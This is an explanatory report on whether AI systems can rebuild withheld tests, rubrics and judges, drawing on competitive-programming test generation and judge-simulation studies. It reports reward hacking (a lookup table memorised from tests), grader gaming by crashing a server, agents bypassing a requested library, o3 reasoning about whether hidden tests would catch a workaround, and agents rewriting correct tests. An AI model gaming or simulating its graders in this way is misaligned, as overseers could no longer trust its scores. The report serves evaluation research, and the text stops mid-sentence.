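# AI systems reconstructing withheld scorers and tests

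## Why designers withhold scorers, and the argument that it does not help

A scorer is anything that grades the output of an AI system. It can be a suite of automatic tests, a numerical metric, a human rater, or a second model that marks the work against a list of requirements. Developers use scorers to train systems, to choose between versions of them and to report how good they are. They often withhold the scorer, which means the system being graded cannot see what the scorer contains and, in many cases, never learns its grade. Some argue that withholding the scorer protects very little once a system is good enough to write its own version of it.

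### A sorting function and its graders

Suppose a developer asks a model for a function that sorts a list of numbers in ascending order. That request is the specification, the statement of what the output should do. The model that writes the function is the generator. The developer keeps a file of twenty tests, each of which runs the function on an input and compares the result with the correct one. For example, given 3, 1, 2, the function should return 1, 2, 3. Testers call the part that records the correct result the test oracle. A developer who also cares about readable code might add a judge, a person or model that reads the function and grades it, usually with a rubric (a written list of criteria). Researchers also call a scorer a verifier when its job is to decide whether an answer is right.

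The tests may not match the specification. The request does not say whether the function may reorder the caller's own list or must return a new one, but a hidden test can require one or the other. Twenty tests also cannot cover every possible list, so a function that stored the twenty expected answers in a table and sorted nothing would pass them all. This would be reward hacking, which means gaining a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a set of 30 large programming tasks, describes an agent that was supposed to write a compiler but produced a 2,900-line lookup table of inputs memorised from tests it could see.

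### Tuning before release and search in use

Developers can point a system at a scorer before they release it. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, sets this out for prompts, the standing instructions that steer a model. The developer looks for the set of prompts Π* with the highest average score:

Π* = argmax over Π of E[ μ(Φ(x; Π, Θ), m) ]

Here Φ is the system, x a task input, Θ the model's fixed weights, m the reference information for that task and μ the metric, which returns a number between 0 and 1. A budget limits how many times the developer may run the system. Chen's simplified procedure samples a few worked examples, has a frozen model propose a prompt from them, scores the prompt on validation tasks, keeps the best so far and repeats. Scoring takes up nearly all of the effort, accounting for 50 of every 51 runs on one benchmark. The result is a fixed prompt, which the released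 system uses without needing the scorer.

The alternative is to let the released system search while it works, by drafting an answer, consulting a scorer, then revising or trying again. The simplest version is best-of-n selection, where the system produces n candidates and keeps the one a scorer ranks highest. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) describes a common refinement, where a noisy but easily computed signal sorts the candidates and a more demanding verifier checks only the few that look promising. Some products openly give the system access to a scorer. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Define outcomes* describes an agent whose user writes a rubric. A grader with a separate context marks the agent's work against the rubric, and the agent receives the grader's explanation for its next attempt.

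Designers mostly withhold a scorer to keep it from guiding this kind of search, but the search can continue without it. In *HERO*, Lu, Ossowski and colleagues (2026) first used verified outcomes on training tasks to tune a prompt for writing database queries and Python functions, which raised the share of correct first answers by 7.6 points on average. At test time they removed the reference solutions and correctness labels, but the system kept refining its answers. It ran each revised program, rejected any that failed the available checks, and had the model that wrote the revision judge whether the evidence supported it. Refining with these checks in place of the missing scorer added another 2.0 points, though some of that gain may have come from verified training examples that the system could look up.

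### What a designer can hold back

A scorer's contents are the test files, with their inputs and expected outputs, or the text of a rubric and its reference answers. Its verdicts are the grades it returns, and its criteria are the rules that determine which outputs are better. A designer can withhold any of these and disclose the others. For example, someone who is told that the tests for a sorting program include empty lists and repeated numbers has learned some of the criteria without reading the tests.

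Benchmarks combine these in different ways. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had coding agents rebuild a web data table as a reusable library and scored the result with 222 hidden tests. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could run the tests and see whether each named test passed, but could not see their source code. In 7 of those 12 runs, the finished demo bypassed the requested library for at least one function, compared with none of the six runs without access. Zhao and colleagues did roughly the reverse. Their specification told agents that the software would face realistic use combining many features, but they hid the tests of such use and gave agents no results from them.

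Each of the 60 software tasks in *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) pairs a deliberately vague request with a rubric, no part of which enters the agent's environment until the agent has finished. The paper uses rubrics instead of hidden unit tests because a single test suite would force every valid solution into the same form, and because some tasks call for a review or a plan instead of code. Of the 374 criteria that can fail an attempt outright, 203 are not tagged for functional correctness. Many of these cover matters such as whether the agent's final report claims a check that the agent never ran.

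A system that can submit work and see its grades without limit has little need to reconstruct the scorer, because it can adjust its work after each grade. The argument about reconstruction is therefore strongest when the designer withholds or limits the grades.

### What withholding is for

One reason designers withhold a scorer is to stop the system from exploiting flaws in it. The essay *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) describes a verifier as a crude proxy for what people want, which cannot distinguish an honestly derived answer from one copied from a stolen answer key. Hamin and Edelman, writing in late 2025 for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), use the term "grader gaming" for solutions that exploit a gap in an automated scorer without fulfilling the spirit of the task. At least 4.8% of CAISI's own logs from one set of cybersecurity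 tasks contained a success that the model achieved by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness.

Secrecy would not have prevented that, since crashing a server requires no knowledge of the hidden tests. Designers therefore combine withholding with access control. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long coding projects, the verifier rebuilds each program from source and runs it under a restricted account that cannot read the expected outputs or write to the file holding the reward. Reconstruction threatens only the secrecy, because even an accurate simulation of a judge does not give a system write access to the judge's grade file.

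Designers also withhold scorers to limit how hard a system can search for a high score, since search is much more effective when the system can see the verdict on each attempt. Suppose one draft in twenty passes a set of hidden sorting tests, and half of the passing drafts are wrong in ways the tests miss. A system that submits a single draft passes 5% of the time, and passes with a wrong program 2.5% of the time. If it can draw fifty independent drafts, see the verdict on each, and submit one that passes, its chance of passing rises to 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, and its chance of passing with a wrong program rises to about 46%. Search raises both rates by the same factor, without any cheating or change in the tests.

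Zhao and colleagues found something like this in practice. They measured the gap Δ, the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on held-out tests, as agents searched against the visible suite. More search did not reliably close the gap, and in the worst cases, at the 90th percentile, it often widened. They count any positive gap as reward hacking. This is a broad use of the term, because an agent that makes an honest attempt but integrates features poorly also produces a gap.

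The remaining purpose is to keep the final grade as independent evidence. A test score is evidence about performance on unseen tasks only if nobody selected the work for doing well on that test. Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026), in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, warn that teams who patch an agent using its failures on the evaluation set end up measuring memorisation, and they recommend keeping development tasks separate from a withheld set. They offer a design proposal without experiments, but the point is standard statistics. A score can lose its independence even if the model does nothing wrong. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, states that a measurement's validity depends on whether a solution violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood.

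### A hidden rubric in practice

The CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses most of these devices. It contains 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task is a series of five assignments that an agent must pass in order. More than 50 working professionals wrote the tasks and a rubric for each of the 600 assignments, with 16,125 criteria in all. The agent receives the assignment, the input files and a set of simulated office applications, but never the rubric or the reference answers.

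When the agent submits, a separate judge model with tools starts in a fresh container that the agent cannot access. The judge extracts evidence from the submitted files and the state of the applications, then checks each item against an outcome that the human author fixed in advance. Every item must pass. The agent is told the verdict because a pass unlocks the next level. In the stricter setting, the agent gets one submission per level and no diagnosis. In the looser setting, if the first submission fails, the agent also learns which broad rubric category went wrong and may revise once.

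That looser setting raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and agent software. It adds both the hint and a second attempt, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from the leaked category. Even with both, the best system cleared only 47.7% of levels. The cap on submissions limits search here more than the sealed rubric does, because an agent with unlimited attempts could work towards a pass using only the verdicts.

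An agent could guess part of such a rubric from the assignment. In one ladder, a chip team's lead asks what moving to a newer version of their processor core would involve. The agent must list every port and parameter that changed, find which bug fixes affect the team's chip, and reply by email with a workbook and a short note. The rubric for that level has 25 criteria. Anyone who reads the assignment can draft some plausible ones, such as that the workbook omits no changed port and that the reply went out by email. The correct list of ports is harder to produce, because the agent has to derive it from the two versions of the core. If it misreads them, its own checklist will contain the same error as its answer.

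### The argument in four premises

The case against withholding circulates in pieces, and no single publication appears to state it whole. What follows is a reconstruction.

1. A capable system can build a substitute scorer from what it still has: the task, the specification, its general knowledge, and whatever its training left behind.
2. The substitute agrees closely enough with the original.
3. The system will build the substitute and use it.
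4. Using it brings back what the designer withheld the scorer to prevent.

If all four hold, withholding gives little protection.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) addresses a closely related theoretical problem, how to train a system to report what it believes about things its developers cannot observe. Its example is a weather model that reads temperature, rainfall and wind, and that people also want to ask about sunshine, which nobody measured. Developers can reward correct answers about the measured quantities, but an honest model and a model that has learned to predict what the evaluators would mark as correct would both earn that reward. If the evaluators make no mistakes in training, the two models behave alike there, so feedback that depends only on behaviour cannot distinguish them. The theorem shows that no training method based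 on such feedback can guarantee that it won't produce the second model, but it does not give the probability of that outcome. It concerns systems that received feedback throughout training, so it is more relevant to what a system might bring to a task than to building a scorer from scratch.

To show that AI systems can build substitutes for a withheld scorer, an experimenter would give a system the specification without the scorer, ask it for tests or a rubric, and check whether the result runs and separates good work from bad. The experimenter would also have to rule out memorization, because a model that was trained on the benchmark may be reproducing its tests. That would be a leak, which calls for a different remedy.

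A single agreement percentage can be misleading. If 90% of outputs pass the real tests, a substitute that passes everything agrees 90% of the time but is useless. Heiner and colleagues found that three candidate model judges, given the rubric, each matched a software engineer on 85–86% of verdicts, about as often as two engineers matched each other. A reconstruction made without the rubric is unlikely to do better. The agreement that counts is on the candidates a search selects, because the search favours outputs that the substitute overrates. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) adds that generating good answers and recognising them are distinct problems, and that a misaligned evaluator can still favour wrong answers. This premise therefore depends heavily on the generator-verifier gap, which is how much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one.

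Evidence about whether a system will build a substitute scorer on its own has to come from systems that were not told to build one. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), published on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya collected examples of "metagaming", their term for reasoning about grading or oversight outside the task as presented, whether or not the model guesses correctly. Given an impossible coding task, a training version of OpenAI's o3 model considered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted, and whether they would catch its workaround. Metagaming appeared in 58.3% of the released o3's samples on that task. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic, from models not directly comparable, reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns. A model that thinks about a hidden test also may not go on to write one and optimise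 against it. However, a substitute may not depend on the model's inclinations, since developers can build one into the surrounding software, as Lu and colleagues did.

Testing the last premise requires comparing the same system with no scorer, with its own substitute, and with the real scorer. The premise holds if the substitute has most of the effects of access to the real scorer, including the harms. The result could easily differ between the purposes of withholding a scorer. To exploit a flaw in the sorting tests, a system needs a substitute that reproduces the flaw. A substitute built from the specification will tend to check that lists come out sorted, so optimising against it yields a function that sorts. To restore search, the substitute only has to rank candidates in roughly the right order. The final grade stays independent unless the two scorers miss the same errors, which is a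 real concern when models from the same family write the hidden tests and the substitute.

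## Writing tests that stand in for a hidden test suite

Most of what researchers know about rebuilding a hidden test suite comes from competitive programming. Sites such as Codeforces and AtCoder publish problems, run each submitted program against hidden tests with time and memory limits, and return a verdict. Many of these sites never release the tests, so researchers who want to train models on the problems have models write replacements. They can then check how well the replacement tests work by comparing their verdicts with the site's. Tests are easier to reconstruct for contest problems than for ordinary software work, because a contest problem statement specifies which inputs are allowed and usually determines the correct output, while ordinary software requests often do neither.

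### Choosing inputs and checking that they are valid

A model can write small inputs directly and write scripts to print large ones. For a sorting function, the small inputs might be an empty list, a single number and a list with repeats. In *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025), the model starts with ten small inputs that imitate the examples in the problem statement, then adds random inputs drawn from the permitted ranges. If the problem has only a few possible answers, such as yes or no, the model instead writes one script per answer, so that the tests don't nearly all have the same answer. Finally, the model describes some plausible but flawed programs, works out when each would fail, and writes scripts that generate inputs to trigger those failures.

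One AtCoder problem shows why that last step matters. A player starts on any square in a row of squares of different heights and can keep moving right as long as the next square is no higher. The task is to find the longest possible run of moves. A slow program that checks the run from every square separately passes random tests, because nearly every run is short when the heights are random. One of the model's scripts generated a row of 100,000 squares in descending order, on which the same program needs about five billion steps and runs out of time.

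Test inputs also have to obey the rules in the problem statement, or a correct program can fail. For example, if a task asks for an order in which to do a set of jobs, and a test contains two jobs that each depend on the other, no right answer exists. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a model write validators, programs that check an input against the statement's rules. They ran these on CodeContests, an older dataset that included extra tests made by altering existing ones. Only 67.1% of its 1.18 million generated tests were valid. For more than 4,000 problems, the old tests rejected at least nine in ten correct programs. The two main causes were invalid inputs and tests that accepted only one answer when several were right.

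Validators can also be wrong, so *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) has a model write 10 valid inputs and 30 that narrowly break a rule. The model then writes three candidate validators, and *AutoCode* keeps the one that classifies the most inputs correctly. This step needs only the problem statement, so a system without access to the hidden tests could do the same.

### Why the expected output is the hard part

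A test needs a valid input and an oracle, which supplies the expected output for that input. Software researchers call the difficulty of obtaining a correct oracle the test oracle problem. The expected output is easy to work out by hand when the task is sorting three numbers, but for a hard problem, working it out means solving the very problem the test was meant to help the system solve.

A test can sometimes check an output without a known correct answer. For example, a list is correctly sorted if its numbers ascend and are the same numbers as in the input. *Solvita* (2026), a system for competitive programming, has a model write checkers that verify an output this way instead of comparing it with a reference. The approach works best when the problem statement defines a right answer by conditions that are easy to test. It helps much less when the output is a single number, such as a count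 of possible routes, because the number alone doesn't show whether it is right.

Another way to get expected outputs is to write a second program that is simple but very slow, and run it only on small inputs. He et al. give the example of a card game in which wildcards can stand for any of seven letters, and the task is to say whether two rows of cards can match. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not solve the problem directly, but it could write a program that tried every replacement for every wildcard. That program was too slow for long rows but produced the right output on every small test. Such programs can't supply expected outputs for large inputs, where many efficient but faulty programs fail.

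Most published systems avoid the problem by using solutions that people wrote. He and colleagues normally run up to eight human programs on each input and keep the outputs if two of the programs agree on more than 90% of the inputs. Wang and colleagues run a known correct solution. *CodeContests-O* (2026) starts from an official reference solution and a set of programs already labelled correct or incorrect. AutoCode also needs a reference solution because its checker compares each candidate's output with the reference output. Its main results therefore measure how well a model chooses inputs and compares outputs once it has the right answers. A deployed system working on a new task has no accepted human solution to run.

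### Replacing a known answer with agreement

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, found a way to do without the human solution. The same model writes many candidate programs and many tests, guessing the expected output of each test. Any single guess may be wrong. CodeT runs every program on every test, puts programs that pass exactly the same tests into one group, and gives each group a score:

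score = (number of programs in the group) × (number of tests they pass)

It then returns a program from the group with the highest score. The paper illustrates this with the task of squaring a number, using three programs and five tests. The values below are invented to match its diagram, and the last two tests are wrong.

| Test | n × n | n to the power 2 | n + n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gives 9 | pass | pass | fail |
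| 2 gives 4 | pass | pass | pass |
| 0 gives 0 | pass | pass | pass |
| 1 gives 2 | fail | fail | pass |
| 3 gives 6 | fail | fail | pass |

The two correct programs form a group that passes three tests, so they score 2 × 3 = 6. The doubling program passes four tests on its own and scores 1 × 4 = 4. Counting only passed tests would have selected the doubling program. CodeT selects a correct program because two programs behaved identically and no other program behaved like the doubling program.

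This relies on wrong programs being wrong in different ways. Suppose the system simply picks the largest group, and 10% of the candidates are right. If the other 90% are scattered over dozens of errors, the correct group is still the largest. But if 30% of the candidates share the same mistake, the system picks that group instead, and drawing more candidates only makes that outcome more certain.

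On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, CodeT raised the share that OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved with a single answer from 47.0% to 65.8%. On contest problems from the original CodeContests set, the share rose from 0.7% to 2.1%. The model rarely wrote correct solutions to the contest problems, so there were few for CodeT to select by agreement.

The same limit applies to much stronger models on harder problems. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) drew 5,000 programs for each part of each problem at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) and grouped those that gave identical outputs on 100 model-written inputs. Submitting from the largest groups first earned 299.87 points out of 600, about the same as submitting programs at random, which earned 300.10. The score rose to 446.75, enough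 for a gold medal, when a model compared one program from each group with programs from other groups and the system submitted from the groups that won most often. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI had used similar groups for its o1-ioi model. OpenAI ranked candidates partly by penalties, such as one for failing the public examples, and tuned the penalties by simulating submissions to earlier olympiads.

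Newer methods use agreement to build or filter the tests themselves. *DuET* (2026) predicts a test's expected output by a weighted vote that combines results from running generated code with results from a model working through pseudocode step by step. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) compares generated tests with generated programs and discards the tests that the comparison marks as invalid.

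### How closely the verdicts match

Zhou and colleagues report that AutoCode's verdicts agreed with official ones 91.1% of the time on 7,538 older problems and 98.7% of the time on 720 recent ones. The rise doesn't show that AutoCode improved, because the model writing the test suites and the programs under test changed along with the problems. For the older problems, OpenAI's o3 wrote the suites and the programs were human submissions, half of them correct. For the recent ones, GPT-5 wrote the suites and the programs were AI-written, three-quarters of them wrong, so a suite that rejected everything would have agreed with 75% of the official verdicts.

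Error rates are more informative, and they allow a rough comparison with suites built without a human solution. He et al. built such suites for 165 AtCoder problems and tested them on 50 programs per problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a slow program to supply the expected outputs for ten small, awkward inputs. Each suite also had one input of maximum size, which a program passed if it finished in time. They compared this with an earlier method in which the model guesses inputs and outputs together, and a second model's solution is used to filter out suspect tests.

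| Suite | Where the expected outputs came from | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 7,538 older problems | Reference solution | 3.7% | 14.1% |
| Zhou and colleagues, 720 recent problems | Reference solution | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| He and colleagues, slow program | The model's own program | 17.7% | 2.2% |
| He and colleagues, earlier method | The model's guesses, then a filter | 32.5% | 2.6% |

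The rows come from different problems and different generations of model, so the table can't show how much of the gap is due to the missing reference solution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and a current model would probably do better. A result from AutoCode also suggests this. When its model invented new problems and wrote its own solutions, 86% of the solutions were correct. Keeping only problems where the solution agreed with a slow program raised that to 94%.

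When correct programs are rare, even a test suite that accepts few wrong programs can be unreliable. Suppose 2% of a model's programs are right, and a suite accepts all of those along with 1.5% of the wrong ones. About four in ten of the programs that pass will be wrong. He and colleagues saw this effect in their main suites, which drew on human solutions. Of the programs by a small Qwen model that passed, 95% were correct on the easiest problems and 56% on the hardest. A system that searches for a passing program on a hard task runs the same risk of finding a wrong one.

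### Catching what the official tests miss

A generated suite can also disagree with the official one because the official one is wrong. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave five coding agents the statements of 106 AtCoder problems and one accepted human solution for each. The agents wrote up to 50 inputs per problem without seeing the official tests or the programs being audited. The researchers ran these inputs on 20,375 programs that AtCoder had accepted. Inputs from OpenAI's Codex exposed 589 of the programs as wrong, and the five agents together exposed at least 906.

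Each finding was checked against the output of eight accepted human solutions. Slow programs resolved disagreements, and a validator confirmed that the failing input was legal. The agents thus chose the inputs, and human-written programs again supplied the answers.

The agents' suites caught between 91.9% and 93.2% of the programs that AtCoder had rejected for faulty logic, and the official tests caught 93.6% when the researchers reran them. The same number of random inputs scored 10.9 percentage points below the official tests. The models may have seen these problems in training, so memorisation could explain some of the agents' results, although at most 5.5% of any agent's non-trivial inputs matched official ones. The researchers also tested Claude Code on 41 Codeforces problems published after its model's training data ended. Its suites caught 95.2% of 63 wrong programs that at least one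 of the compared methods had caught, while the best older method caught 80.9%.

The two kinds of suite miss different programs. The official tests caught 1,136 rejected programs that Codex's tests missed, so Codex's tests would be a poor guide to what the official ones miss.

### Predicting the verdict with no solution at all

In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) used the setup closest to that of a deployed system. They trained Arbiter, a 35-billion-parameter model, to review one program at a time using only the problem statement, the program's source code and a sandbox for running code. Arbiter predicts whether the official tests would accept the program. If it predicts a rejection, it usually also writes an input that should make the program fail.

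When the researchers rewarded only correct verdicts, the model almost stopped running tests, because 85% of the training programs were faulty and it could earn most of the reward by answering "wrong" every time. They therefore made three-quarters of the reward for rejecting a program depend on providing an input that actually broke it.

On 900 programs from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad contests, Arbiter's verdicts matched the official ones 87.4% of the time, up from 71.4% for the same model before this training. Two-thirds of the programs were wrong, so rejecting them all would have scored 66.7%. The best larger model in the comparison reached 90.8% on the harder problems without running any code. Across this set and another, Arbiter produced a working counterexample for only 62.7% of the wrong programs.

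The paper also measures how much of the benefit of using the real scorer such a substitute recovers. For each problem in LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, a Qwen model wrote 64 programs. Picking one at random solved 66.2% of the problems, and picking with the official verdicts would have solved 86.3%. Picking with eight Arbiter reviews per program solved 84.6%, about nine-tenths of the possible gain. On OJBench, a harder set, the reviews recovered about four-fifths of the possible gain.

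In one setting, a model scored higher with substitute feedback than with official feedback. The IOI limits each contestant to 50 submissions per problem, and each submission returns a score with no explanation. On the 2026 problems, the open model GPT-OSS-120B had an expected score of 334.6 when it revised its programs using official feedback and 385.5 when it used Arbiter's, which is above the gold-medal line of 361.1. Arbiter's reviews describe the suspected fault and use no submissions, but they required extra computing, which the comparison did not equalise. Even so, the cap on submissions did not stop the search, because most of it relied on Arbiter's feedback instead.

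Arbiter's training set, however, consisted of 20,000 programs for other problems, with official verdicts from contest sites. Withholding the tests for one problem gives little protection when verdicts are available for thousands of similar problems. If nobody in a field released verdicts, developers would have nothing comparable to train on.

### What a builder's own tests leave out

These systems are designed to write or predict tests. An agent that builds software also writes tests as it works, but those tests often check less. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services: one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans. Each had a written specification of ten requirements and a few visible tests. The model wrote a program and its own tests, and revised both until everything passed. Over five runs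 per service, all 15 final programs passed the hidden suites.

The researchers then ran the model's tests on 46 versions of the services, each containing one deliberate fault. The tests caught 85.1% of the faults on average. Tests written by the same model in a fresh context, without the builder's conversation or tests, caught 95.4%. Tests written by GPT-5.5 in the same role caught 85.1%, the same as the builder's. The difference between the builder and the fresh context comes from only 12 faults, because the two did equally well on the other 34.

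The faults that the builder's tests missed were mostly in subtle interactions that the builder had programmed correctly but never tested. For example, a retried payment should count as the same payment even if the user has logged in again since. The builder got this right every time, but none of its tests would have failed on a version that got it wrong.

The fresh context also read the program, received slightly altered versions of it that its tests had failed to catch, and used about 126,000 additional tokens per run. A verifier that saw only the specification caught 90.6%, which suggests that a separate second attempt helps even without the program, though it also used extra computing.

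The hidden-suite result is harder to reconcile with the argument about withholding. The builder's tests were an incomplete copy of the hidden suite, but the builder still passed the suite because it had understood the specification. A strong model with a precise specification may not need a reconstructed scorer to score well. The study can't show whether a better copy would have helped, because no program had room to improve.

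The experiment does show that a few wrong tests can make a suite reject a correct program. After excluding failures caused by a defect in the researchers' own test software, only 0.7% of the tests written in a fresh context contradicted the reference program's behavior. Yet even with that defect corrected, requiring a program to pass every test would have blocked a correct one in 8 of the 15 runs. If 1% of tests are wrong and the errors are independent, a suite of 100 tests has a 63% chance of containing at least one wrong test. A system that assumes its own tests are always right will sometimes break working code to make them pass.

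Agents in everyday use often write tests that check very little. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined 86,156 test-file changes that five coding agents submitted to public software projects. In 80.2% of them, the added lines contained no explicit assertion (a line that checks a result) or only a weak one, such as a check that a function returned something. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, because a file that an agent edited may already have contained good assertions. Among newly created files, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The data end in July 2025, and the study classified changes by matching text patterns, which cannot show whether an assertion checks the right thing. Still, an agent's ability to write a demanding suite on request is poor evidence that it will write one unasked.

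### When the code and the tests share a mistake

A test suite based on a misreading of the specification is harder to fix than one with too few tests, because the program is usually based on the same misreading. Chen and colleagues describe a real case in which the task was to sort a list in ascending order if the sum of its first and last values is odd, and in descending order if that sum is even. The wording was clumsy, and some programs added up the whole list instead.

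For the list 1, 3, 2, the first and last values add up to 3, so the answer should be 1, 2, 3. The mistaken programs add up the whole list, get 6, and return 3, 2, 1. A test written from the same misreading has 3, 2, 1 as its expected output, so these programs pass it. Four programs with this error outranked three correct ones.

Such cases were common with the weaker models of 2022. For 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems, one of CodeT's models wrote a correct program that did not reach the top group. Chen and colleagues traced about a fifth of these to ambiguous wording, missed corner cases and similar faults, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the task. Xie and colleagues found fewer in 2026. They had AI-written programs vote on the expected output for 1,795 test inputs, and a shared wrong answer outvoted the right one on 15 of them. Those programs had already passed the public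 examples, which would have removed many of the cruder misreadings.

In 1986 Knight and Leveson reported that independently developed programs still failed in correlated ways. Sion and April apply this finding to coding agents. A separate tester helps only if it doesn't pick up the builder's interpretation by reading the builder's code or notes. Even a tester that has seen neither may misread the same sentence as the builder if both are copies of one model, because they share their training. Sion and April expected to find shared misreadings but saw none, because the builder's programs were correct. Using a second provider's model added nothing, but since there were no misreadings to catch, we still don't know whether a different model would catch one.

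Letting an agent edit its own tests adds another risk. *TDD-Agent* (2026) has a model write tests before the program and lets it change either one when a test fails. The model can then fix a wrong test, but it can also change a correct test to match a wrong program, and the final report looks the same in both cases.

When a model misreads the specification in the same way in both its program and its tests, the tests normally become a less accurate reconstruction of the hidden suite, because the people who wrote the hidden tests read the specification correctly. If a similar model wrote the hidden tests, both suites may contain the same mistake, and a program with that error would pass both.

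## Simulating a hidden judge

When the hidden scorer is a judge, a system can try to predict the grade by grading its own answer as the judge would. Having been trained on a judge's grades may also help, because such training changes the probabilities the system gives to different answers, and under some assumptions the change reveals what the judge preferred.

### Grading with and without the answer key

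Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, measured how much a model judge depends on being given the correct answer. They used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as what the median efficiency of a group of devices was, and computed the correct answers from a database of 45,441 device records. Six versions of a question-answering system, all built on the open model Qwen3-14B, wrote 4,530 answers, of which only 20.4% were correct.

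Claude Opus 5.5 and two Qwen models then marked each answer as correct or incorrect. In one condition, the judge had the computed answer and a rule for how close to it an answer had to be. In another, it had the research passages the answering system had retrieved and any database queries. In the last, it had only the question and the answer.

| Judge | What it had | Agreement with the truth | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
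|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Answer key | 99.4% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 86.1% | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Question and answer | 84.9% | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Answer key | 88.4% | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 67.7% | 30.1% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Question and answer | 55.2% | 45.7% | 41.1% |

The 84.9% is only slightly better than the 79.6% a judge would have scored by rejecting every answer. Nearly four in ten of the answers that Claude accepted without the key were wrong. The retrieved passages barely helped it, since eight passages can't establish a median across hundreds of papers. On questions that compared materials or asked about trends over time, Claude's verdicts without the key were no better than chance.

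Qwen3-14B wrote the answers, so its results as a judge are the closest the study comes to a system marking its own work. Without the answer key, it ranked the version that answered purely from memory as the best of the six. That version was right 4.2% of the time, and Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of its wrong answers. A weak judge's general leniency may explain this just as well as a faulty memory shared by judge and writer, since the smaller Qwen3-8B accepted even more of the wrong answers (91.3%).

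A system can predict a hidden judge's verdicts without knowing the correct answers, and the judge may not have the answer key either. When Han and colleagues had Claude grade 300 answers a second time without the key, it repeated its own verdict 97.3% of the time. Someone who knew every correct answer would match Claude's verdicts only about 85% of the time, so a copy of Claude would predict them better. The copy would also reproduce Claude's mistakes. For example, Claude accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from the version that queried the database, so a system that simulated Claude would find that such answers often pass.

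A judge that has the reference answers is much harder to simulate. Its verdicts are almost always correct, so a copy without the answers would match only about 85% of them. The Continual Learning Exam, whose outcomes are fixed in advance, uses this kind of judge. If a system has a copy of the judge, hiding the reference answers is more effective than hiding the judge's identity.

The 97.3% is probably an upper limit for this judge, because the second grading used the same instructions as the first, and a system facing a hidden judge would have to guess them.

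### Working out a rubric from past grades

Examples of graded work can reduce the guesswork in simulating a hidden judge. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricForge, a method that writes a judge's rubric from records of an agent's work, each labelled with whether the agent really succeeded. One set of records came from simulated customer service and the other from a simulated shop.

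RubricForge has a model judge training examples using an initial rubric. A model then reviews the wrong verdicts and rewrites the rubric, and the cycle repeats. RubricForge keeps the version that agrees best with the labels on a separate validation set and applies it unchanged to new tasks. Throughout, the judging model stays the same and can read the agent's record but can't inspect the booking system or the shop.

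Model judges often pass an agent that fluently reports success when the booking actually failed, and the method aims to correct this. On the customer-service tasks, agreement with the validation labels rose from 65.4% to 76.9%, but that overstates the gain because RubricForge used the same labels to choose the rubric. On new tasks, its verdicts were not significantly more accurate than those of a judge with a generic, hand-written rubric. It passed fewer failed attempts, 11.5% against 17.3%, but the difference came from only three records.

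So this is weak evidence that a system can recover a hidden rubric. The experiment used one 7-billion-parameter model as both agent and judge, and a current frontier model would probably write better rubrics. The labels were real outcomes rather than another judge's opinions, but the procedure doesn't require that. If the labels were a hidden judge's past verdicts, the same search would favour a rubric that matched the judge, including any tendency to pass failed attempts that are fluently written.

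The method needs verdicts to learn from, as did Arbiter, the program reviewer that learned from verdicts on other contest problems. But it doesn't need many. The customer-service set had 173 labelled records in total, so if a designer withholds the rubric but publishes a few hundred graded examples, someone could use them to try to reconstruct it.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

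A system without a copy of the hidden judge can still predict the judge's mistakes if its own model tends to make the same ones. Models from one family often share training data, and one may be a modified version of another, so they may prefer the same styles and make the same misreadings. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) summarises studies in which judges preferred answers from their own family, and others in which they preferred answers from models that behaved similarly. A system that simulated a judge from its own family could reproduce that favouritism without first detecting it.

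Researchers measure shared mistakes with a correlation, which is 0 if two judges err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.391. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the items, while independent errors would be expected to produce less than one such item.

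Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

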